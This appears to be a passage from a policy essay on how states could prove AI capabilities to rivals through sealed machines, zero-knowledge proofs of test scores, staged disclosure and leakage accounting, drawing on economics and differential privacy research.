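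Schlegel and Sun apply the same idea to war. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons, the generals negotiate a settlement, and neither can later use what he saw to plan an attack. People can't forget on command, but Schlegel and Sun think AI agents could inside TEEs. In principle, Japan could have let a Russian AI agent of this kind read its war plan in 1904 without giving the plan to the Russian army.

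Suppose an agent forgets the evidence it saw and returns only with advice to give up 80 per cent of a disputed prize. Its government might doubt the advice and refuse the deal, or accept it and change its mind a year later. In either case, it couldn't look at the evidence again. The agent therefore has to bring back at least a conclusion, such as a 95 per cent chance that the other side would win. The capability's owner can't ask the rival to forget that conclusion, because the concession depends on it.

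### Disclosing only if the other side commits

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers a strong country that refuses inspection because inspectors would also see its weak point, which is in one of two places. Suppose its opponent would gain 10 by attacking the right place and lose 15 by attacking the wrong one. If the opponent has to guess, it expects to lose 2.5, so it attacks neither. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and gain 10. Without an inspection, however, if the opponent thinks the country is probably weak, it offers too little and they fight.

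In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each country acts through a program that can take account of the other's program before deciding anything. The strong country's program reveals its information only if the other program is committed to revealing its own, offering an acceptable settlement and leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. They prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each side does at least as well as it would under the worst punishment the other could inflict without revealing its own information. Peace is one of these outcomes in this example.

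If each program waits for the other's decision, neither may ever reach one. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulate the other program and respond to what it does. The chain of simulations eventually reaches a point where both cooperate unconditionally, and every earlier step copies that cooperation. A cheat can exploit this to gain at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2 per cent of that payoff if *ε* is 1 per cent.

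The programs also need to examine each other without revealing everything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the two AI agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if either copy tries to send out information the other side has refused to disclose. A TEE could serve as this box.

They acknowledge that present institutions and AI systems can't make commitments this strong. A program might promise to leave the weak point alone, but once the government knew where it was, its generals could attack anyway. It would be safer to disclose strength without disclosing the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that such partial disclosure is sometimes enough, and a sealed test that outputs only a score would provide it.

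Conditional disclosure could still help two states that both want to prove a capability. They could test both systems in sealed machines that release the two scores together or not at all, so that neither state reveals its strength alone. But if the scores were close, both states might neglect safety to get ahead, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

### Proving a test score without revealing the model

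A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he hasn't learned which ball is which colour.

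An owner could prove a model's test score in a similar way:

1. It commits to the weights by publishing a hash of them.
2. The rival supplies the questions.
3. The owner runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced its answers to those questions.
4. It also proves that an agreed grading program gave those answers a particular score.
5. The rival checks the proofs with its own software.

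A cryptographic proof shows the rival the score and that a single fixed model produced it. The weights stay hidden, and the model's answers can too. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) demonstrates proofs of accuracy with private weights on models up to medium-sized transformers, the type of network used in language models.

The rival can check the calculation without repeating it. The owner's software turns the calculation into equations between polynomials, and if any step is false, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so comparing them at a point chosen at random from a set of about 10<sup>37</sup> has a negligible chance of missing the difference. *Sable*, a recent proof system, draws its test points from a set of about that size.

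The rival has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the owner, an examiner or a chip maker. Its own cryptographers can study the mathematics and write the software.

### What proofs cost

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The paper proposes a much faster method that checks only a random sample of the calculation. However, each proof includes some of the model's weights, so the method doesn't suit an owner who wants to keep them secret.

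In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) used one graphics chip to prove a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights. The proof took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Across the tests of this model, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running it. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, though, and closed weights would leak after about 20,000 of them.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it has handled roughly 111 tokens per second on one chip for a model with about 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. By default, each proof checks only one token of the model's output. According to Song, proving takes FlashProve 71 to 93 times as long per chip as an ordinary service takes to read the same text.

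A state would have enough computing power for this. In the earlier example, a demonstration of 300 problems with full reasoning traces came to 6 million tokens, which one chip would take about 15 hours to prove at FlashProve's speed. The obstacle is the length of each trace, about 20,000 tokens. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time, and Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384, so neither could yet prove a whole trace. A leading secret model might also be larger and slower to prove.

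Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary models give slightly different results on different machines. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. Song considers this kind of mismatch a serious flaw for customers, who want to know which model a company ran. It matters less to a rival state, because if the whole-number version solves the problems, the owner has a system that can solve them, even if the original is better.

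### What a valid proof doesn't establish

A proof can confirm that a model turned a certain input into a certain output, but not that the model solved the problem without human help. An owner able to add secret instructions to the input could include an expert's solution for the model to repeat. The owner could also train the model on the answers if it knew the questions in advance. It therefore has to commit to both the weights and any hidden instructions before the rival draws the questions.

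Proofs that check only part of the calculation leave more room for cheating. Song's FlashProve-Next checks a random sample so that companies can run their models unchanged. Its prototype has produced full proofs for a model with 0.6 billion weights. At the default setting, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch companies that save money by secretly using a cheaper model, but a bluffing state could have experts write the crucial steps. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the tokens makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work, and even that tenth could contain the key idea.

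Tests that involve other software are even harder. Song's proofs don't establish that the output of an external tool is true. In a hacking test, the owner could prove that its model wrote certain commands, but not that those commands breached a real network. A TEE suits this test better, because the sealed machine can run both the model and a simulated network.

The buyer may also ask for proof of the wrong thing. Stephenson and colleagues imagine someone who wants a forklift and receives valid proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the product is an elephant. A government could accept proof of a high hacking score and only later realise that each success took a month. An agent that can look at the whole system inside a TEE has a better chance of noticing such problems, because it can choose its next question based on what it sees.

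Besides showing that the feat is possible, a proof may reveal the model's rough size and shape. Song's design, for example, is meant to hide these details but still reveals them approximately for some models.

When the result matters more than how the system found it, the owner could, in principle, prove cryptographically that it has the result without revealing it. The result could be a Lean proof of a theorem, accepted by the standard checker, or an attack that works against a particular version of a program. The cryptographic proof wouldn't have to include running a huge model, but it also wouldn't show that an AI system had found the result. The owner could use this method to demonstrate a flaw in the rival's software without revealing where the flaw is. The rival couldn't repair it at once, but it would know which program to search.

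## Revealing in stages and keeping account of what has leaked

Sealed machines and cryptographic proofs limit what a rival learns from one test, but few governments would give up anything important after a single test. An owner that expects to run several can show a little, wait for something in return and then show a little more. If the rival cheats, the owner loses only what it has shown so far. But the rival keeps everything it learns, so stages that look harmless individually can together give away much of the owner's lead.

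### Selling evidence piece by piece

Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, study a firm deciding whether to hire an agent who may not be competent. A competent agent can prove it, but the firm may then refuse to pay her. They find that she does best by giving away some of the evidence and selling the rest "in dribs and drabs".

A simple example shows how selling in pieces helps. Suppose the firm gains 1 by hiring a competent agent, loses 1 by hiring an incompetent one, and thinks the two are equally likely. Hiring an agent untested is worth nothing on average. A complete test is worth 0.5, because half the time it finds a competent agent, who is worth 1. Suppose also that the agent can charge the full value of a test, and collects the money beforehand because the firm would have no reason to pay afterwards. She then earns 0.5 from a complete test.

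The evidence can be split into two tests. A competent agent always passes both, while an incompetent one passes the first 41 per cent of the time and never passes the second.

1. An agent has a 71 per cent chance of passing the first test. If she does, the firm thinks she is competent with probability 0.71, and hiring her is worth 0.71 − 0.29, or about 0.41. The test is therefore worth 0.71 × 0.41, or 0.29.
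2. The second test lets the firm avoid hiring an incompetent agent who got through the first. That raises the firm's expected gain from 0.41 to 0.71, so this test is worth another 0.29.

A competent agent collects both payments, or 0.59 after rounding. An incompetent agent collects the first payment but usually fails before the second, so she averages 0.41. The firm still pays 0.5 on average, so selling in pieces only moves money from incompetent agents to competent ones. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, describe the same feature of Hörner and Skrzypacz's model: a seller who did not yet know her own type would be indifferent between selling gradually and selling everything at once.

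In general, if the firm's belief is already at least one half, a test that raises it from *p* to *p*′ is worth

(*p*/*p*′) × (2*p*′ − 1) − (2*p* − 1) = 1 − *p*/*p*′.

The agent passes with probability *p*/*p*′, and 2*p* − 1 is the value of hiring at belief *p*. With *k* tests, a competent agent earns the most if each one multiplies the firm's belief by the same amount. She then earns *k*(1 − 2<sup>−1/*k*</sup>) in total, which approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, as the tests become smaller and more numerous.

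A state may lose part of its lead with every test, whereas an agent who reveals a little more than she meant to loses very little. The last column of the table subtracts an invented 0.03 per test for this leakage. This deduction is an extension for the case of rival states and doesn't come from Hörner and Skrzypacz.

| Number of tests | Competent agent's earnings | Earnings after leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
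| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Three tests are best, at 0.529, but two are almost as good. If each test cost 0.06, two would be best, and at a cost above about 0.09 the agent should run only one. An owner therefore gets most of the benefit of staging from the first few stages, and should stop splitting the evidence into more stages once each extra one has a noticeable cost.

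The same arithmetic explains why the agent gives some evidence away. Suppose the firm initially sees only a one-in-five chance that she is competent. It would pay 0.2 for a complete test, but nothing for an easier test that only raised its belief to one half, because at even odds it still gains nothing by hiring her. She should give the easier test away. If she is competent, she will pass it and can then sell the remaining evidence for up to 0.69.

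Rivera Mora and Rodriguez find another reason to offer free samples when the two sides simply disagree. In their example, a manager is 90 per cent sure that her firm's data are safe, so she would pay at most 0.1 to settle the question. A seller of security tests thinks the odds are even. He offers a free test that always raises a doubt if she is wrong, and raises one a ninth of the time if she is right. A doubt lowers her confidence to 50 per cent, and she will then pay 0.5 for a complete test. He puts the chance of this at five in nine, so he expects to earn 0.28. Neither of them knows the truth in this model, whereas an owner knows whether its system works. But a government confident that the owner is bluffing resembles the manager, so the owner should not expect it to pay for the first stage.

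Hörner and Skrzypacz find that a third party can get the agent the full value of her information. In the worked case, a mediator could hold a payment of 1 from the firm, test the agent privately and hand over the money only if she passed. The firm would still pay 0.5 on average, but all of it would go to competent agents. In a 2011 draft, they reported that an agent could also get the full value with side bets and a rich enough set of tests. They are more cautious in the published abstract, where they say that without a third party she keeps only part of it.

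### What the theory needs from states

The firm in the worked case pays with money, which it can divide into any amounts and can't take back. Many concessions between states, such as recognising a border, are all or nothing, and others are easy to reverse. Beijing can restore its ban on exporting gallium when the current suspension ends, but it can't recall gallium that American factories have already received. After each stage, an owner would therefore do better to ask for a shipment, a transfer of money or the dismantling of missiles than for a promise to keep exports open. A restraint that the rival can drop at any time still benefits the owner while it lasts, but it is a poor exchange for evidence that the rival keeps for good.

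The evidence also has to come in pieces. Hörner and Skrzypacz assumed "divisible hard evidence" in a 2010 draft. Solutions to separate problems can be divided this way, since each one adds a little to the rival's belief in the capability, but a flaw in the rival's network can't, because the capability's owner either names it or doesn't.

A rival also has less reason than the firm to buy the next test, because that test may only lead to another demand. So the owner may have to offer something the rival wants at each stage, or show the evidence first and rely on the fear it creates.

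Disclosing gradually also lets the owner learn about the rival. *A model of gradual information disclosure* (Xu, 2021) considers a financial expert who can use her information herself or disclose it to an investor. Some investors always cooperate, while others may betray her, and gradual disclosure reduces the harm a disloyal investor can do. Xu also considers how the expert can gain more by committing to a deadline or a schedule. Gradual disclosure helps less against a rival that is waiting for something worth copying.

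### How leakage adds up

Suppose a demonstration covers 200 problems. If the rival sees only whether the system solved each one, it learns at most 200 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If it already correctly expects the system to solve nine in ten, it learns only about 94 bits. If it instead sees the full solutions, at 5,000 tokens each, it gets a million tokens. Five such demonstrations would give it 1,000 worked solutions. In *s1*, training on that many nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics exam.

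The number of bits disclosed limits how much the rival can learn, but it doesn't measure how useful the information is. One bit confirming that a method works could redirect a research programme, while a million tokens of familiar algebra could be useless.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a working ledger for a different problem. A person wants a cloud company's language model to help with private documents without sending it the documents. A small model on the person's own computer reads them, and the cloud model is meant to receive nothing private beyond the answer. The ledger records an upper limit on the information each answer reveals, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). The median limit was 10 nats, while the average for step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems was 52 to 72. An answer may reveal much less than its limit.

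A cap of 16 nats kept most of the benefit, but *Answer-Only Disclosure* warns that it is too loose to protect a short secret, because 16 nats is enough to spell out any six-digit code. The paper also describes attempts to extract a secret code planted in the documents. In 48 sessions, the answer-only method never exposed the code outside its answers. Another method never gave the code in its answers, but exposed it in 5 of 48 sessions through the drafts it sent to the cloud. An owner that shows only final answers avoids this kind of leak.

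The best-developed rules for adding up leakage come from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it. A hospital might add a small random error to the number of its patients who smoke before publishing it. Let *x* and *x*′ be two versions of the database that differ in one patient's record, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the published figure. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

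P(*M*(*x*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × P(*M*(*x*′) is in *S*) + *δ*.

If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, no patient's record can raise the probability of any result by more than about 10.5 per cent. A nonzero *δ* allows for a small chance that this protection fails.

When the hospital publishes several figures, the simplest composition rule adds up their values of *ε* and of *δ*. A second rule uses the fact that the random errors partly cancel. For *k* figures with the same *ε*, it gives a total of

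*ε*(*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> − 1)*k* + *ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ*′)),

in return for adding *δ*′ to the chance of failure. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ*′ is one in a million, 100 figures cost 10 by simple addition and 6.3 by the second rule. For 10 figures, addition gives 1 and the second rule gives 1.8, so addition is better for a short series.

Both rules assume that the hospital fixes the number of figures and each *ε* in advance. An owner that plans each stage after seeing the rival's response to the last one does not meet this assumption. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) provides two tools for this case. An odometer keeps a running upper limit on the total loss, and a filter stops the series before the loss exceeds a budget. Rogers and colleagues prove that simple addition works for both, even when someone chooses each *ε* along the way. The second rule can fail for values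 chosen this way. A modified version works almost as well for a filter, but any odometer must sometimes be slightly less precise.

*Privacy accounting εconomics* (2022) proposes stopping a repeated calculation once further rounds are unnecessary and saving the rest of the privacy budget for other questions. An owner can do the same by letting the rival end a test early. If the two sides agreed on 20 problems and the rival is satisfied after 5, the owner keeps the other 15 answers for a later stage.

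### Why differential privacy can't hide a skill

Differential privacy protects individual records, but skills are learned from many. The hospital's figures can show that smokers get more lung cancer without revealing whether a particular patient smokes. Similarly, an AI system that solves equations learned to do so from many examples, and would still solve them if its makers had left one out. A rival could learn the whole skill from the system's solutions while learning almost nothing about any one training example. The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups of records. If *ε* is 0.01 for one example, it is 100 for a group of 10,000, which gives effectively no protection.

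If an owner redefined the guarantee to protect the skill itself, the results would have to look nearly the same whether or not the system had the skill, and the demonstration would convince nobody. This is the disclosure paradox in another form, since the owner can't convince the rival of a fact and also hide it. For example, raising the rival's belief from 0.3 to 0.8 means multiplying its odds by more than nine. With *δ* at zero, results that satisfy the redefined guarantee can multiply the odds by at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, so *ε* would have to be at least 2.2.

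An owner can still use the running total and the budget but needs to measure both in a different unit. The most useful unit is months of lead, because the owner can estimate how many months it would lose by training a model on the outputs it plans to show, and can compare that loss with the concession.

Unlike *ε*, months can't simply be added across stages. The rival may learn the same thing twice from two stages that cover the same kind of problem, and may learn more from two that cover different parts of a long task than the separate estimates add up to. The owner should therefore repeat the trial on everything the rival has seen, not only on the latest outputs. If the estimate rises from 1.0 month to 1.6 when the new stage is included, that stage accounts for 0.6 months.

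*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* keeps the query and data budgets separate because several attempts at one problem can be more useful than one. It also specifies what the copier can observe, and does not count the computing the copier does afterwards. An owner's ledger should likewise list the problems, the attempts shown for each and the parts of the output that were visible. The owner should also recheck old entries, because the rival still has those outputs and may learn more from them when better training methods appear.

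### What goes stale

Some of what a rival learns loses its value as the technology moves on. Suppose the owner leaks one unit of useful information each month and a fifth of the existing stock goes stale in the same time. The stock the following month is

new stock = 0.8 × old stock + 1.

Suppose one unit of information leaks each month and a fifth of the existing stock of leaked information goes stale. The stock is 1 after the first month, 1.8 after the second, 2.44 after the third and about 4.7 after a year. It never passes 5, because at that level one unit would go stale each month, offsetting the new leak. An owner that wanted to keep the stock below 4 could leak 0.8 units a month indefinitely.

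This calculation is too optimistic for leaks that keep their value. Knowing that a feat is possible never goes stale, and the rival may already have built an old hint into a system it is still improving. If only half of each month's leak can go stale, the stock reaches about 8.3 units after a year and keeps growing by at least half a unit a month. The owner should therefore record permanent and temporary leaks in separate columns of a ledger, and write off a temporary leak only for a specific reason, such as the public release of a model that shows the same thing.

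### A procedure for staging

These ideas can be combined into a routine with four parts.

1. The owner sets a leakage budget before talks begin. If it is 12 months ahead and needs 9 months to collect and use the concession, it can't afford to lose more than 3. Its estimates are rough, so it might set the budget at 2.5.
2. One office keeps the ledger. It records what the rival saw at each stage, the estimated loss so far and whatever the rival gave in return.
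3. After each stage, the rival takes a reciprocal step of roughly matching value that it can't easily reverse. The owner doesn't begin the next stage until it has received this.
4. A stopping rule ends the series if the next stage would exceed the budget, would cost more in lead time than it gains in belief, or would come before the rival has delivered.

The table applies the routine to an invented series. As in the earlier examples, the rival's belief starts at 0.3, full belief is worth 40 and each month of lead is worth 3.

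| Stage | What the rival sees | Belief afterwards | Gain from this stage | Total months lost | Cost of this stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 pass/fail results from an examiner | 0.45 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5 answers it can check | 0.60 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 20 answers to harder problems | 0.75 | 6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | The reasoning behind 5 answers | 0.80 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

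The owner should stop after stage 3, because stage 4 would lose more than it gains and would also exceed the budget. By the end of stage 3, the owner has gained 18 and lost 4.2. If the rival had refused to deliver after stage 2, the owner would have lost only 0.6 of a month.

The belief column is the hardest to fill in, because officials who are convinced may still pretend to doubt. The rival's deliveries are better evidence of its belief than its delegates' statements. A government that ships a large quantity of a scarce mineral after stage 2 probably took the answers seriously.

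AI companies already stage their releases for commercial and safety reasons. In 2026, for example, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, though AISI had early access to it. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. It could watch how people used each model and withdraw access from anyone who abused it.

A company can give access first to the people it trusts most and then to others, but an owner demonstrating a capability to a rival state has to show its evidence to the viewer it trusts least. The owner also can't withdraw the outputs or see how the rival uses them. It has to rely on the rival's reciprocal step in place of the traffic records that a company would use to spot abuse.

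### The last stage

The series is most likely to break down at the end. In the worked case, the agent loses nothing from the last test, so she has no reason to withhold it after the firm has paid. An owner that loses lead time with every test does have a reason to withhold the last one. A rival that expects the owner to take the last payment and skip the test won't make that payment. The second-to-last test then becomes the last, and the series can break down stage by stage back to the first, much as restraint from copying can.

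Reversing the order doesn't remove the problem. The consultant in Stanford Graduate School of Business's account collects her fee after each task, and the client can end the arrangement at any point. The client pays for each task to get the next one, so it has no such reason to pay for the last task.

The problem is smaller if neither side can identify a last stage. If leaked information becomes outdated fast enough, the owner can continue small demonstrations indefinitely without exceeding its leakage budget. This approach suits a long rivalry better than a race that one side may soon win.

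For a shorter series, the owner can keep the number of stages secret and show its evidence at each stage before the rival pays. If the rival refuses to pay, it then risks missing another stage. The owner has to leave the rival some benefit from continuing, so it can't charge the full value of every test as the agent did. The two sides could also leave the last payment with a mediator, as in the Iranian hostage settlement.

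### What a refusal to continue reveals

If an owner declines to run another test, the rival will wonder whether the system would have failed it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 how far this suspicion can go. Suppose all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and every owner can prove its system's score for free. If the rival assumed that a silent owner's system had the average score of 50, every owner with a higher score would disclose it. The remaining silent owners would then average 25, so every owner above 25 would disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every owner with a score above 0 discloses and the rival treats silence as proof of a score of 0.

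Leakage stops the unravelling. Suppose disclosing loses an owner the equivalent of 10 points. An owner with a score of 20 is then indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, because disclosing leaves it with 10 and the silent owners below it average 10. If the loss is 30 points, every owner below 60 stays silent, and the silent owners average 30. The more a test would leak, the less the rival can conclude from a refusal, as long as the rival knows that the test would leak a lot.

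The rival often doesn't know this. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) analyses costs that vary unpredictably. It shows that when the same situation allows both complete unravelling and an equilibrium in which only some people disclose, the unravelling fails a standard test of whether the listener's beliefs are reasonable. This supports treating a refusal as weak evidence, although a bluffing state can also claim that its next test would leak too much.

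A rival can also infer less from silence if the owner may have nothing to disclose. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) describes sellers who show only sufficiently favourable results, as in a 1985 model by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye. In Dye's model, outsiders can't tell whether a manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Suppose disclosure is free, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the rival thinks there is an even chance that the owner has a system it could test. The owner would then hide any score below about 41, instead of disclosing almost everything.

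Before the first stage, the rival may think the owner has no system ready to test. Afterwards it knows there is one, so refusing to continue looks more suspicious than staying silent at the start would have. An owner that can't safely run a second stage should consider whether to run the first.

A stopping rule fixed in advance makes a refusal to continue easier to believe, since the owner can't stop just because its system has begun to fail. But announcing the rule would tell the rival which stage is the last. To avoid this, the owner can publish a hash of the planned number of stages combined with a random string before it starts, then reveal the number and the string when it stops. The rival can then confirm that the owner had planned to stop there, but couldn't have known beforehand which payment would be the last. This works only if the owner publishes a single hash, since an owner with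 several could reveal the number and string for whichever suited it.

If the owner stops early because the rival didn't deliver, both sides can see why. But if it stops because a new estimate shows more leakage than expected, the rival has only the owner's word for the reason. The owner could ask an outside examiner to run the cancelled test and report only whether the system passed. This would help the rival tell whether the owner was worried about leakage or about the system failing the test.

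### A rival that combines what it has seen

A rival can keep the outputs from every stage and train on them together, so the budget has to cover the whole series. The rival can also split its questions among delegations that appear unrelated. Five groups that each see a different part of the commands in a 32-step network attack may be able to assemble the complete log, even though no group saw more than seven steps.

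The rival can combine disclosures more easily if the owner's agencies and companies each track only their own. A defence ministry might show answers without reasoning while a company sells access to a related model and a safety institute publishes its weaknesses. Each might stay within a sensible limit, but the rival can use all three. The office that keeps the ledger therefore needs to know what companies and other agencies have disclosed, and it should count anything already public as part of the rival's starting point.

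Other states can also pool information with the rival. *Reselling Information* (2020) finds that a seller earns little when buyers can resell what they bought, but it also cites earlier work in which buyers keep information to themselves because it is worth less to them once others have it. A rival might likewise avoid telling its allies what it learns, to preserve its own advantage. But it has no such reason to hide a flaw in the owner's defences, since an ally that attacked the same flaw would weaken the owner, which would benefit them both.
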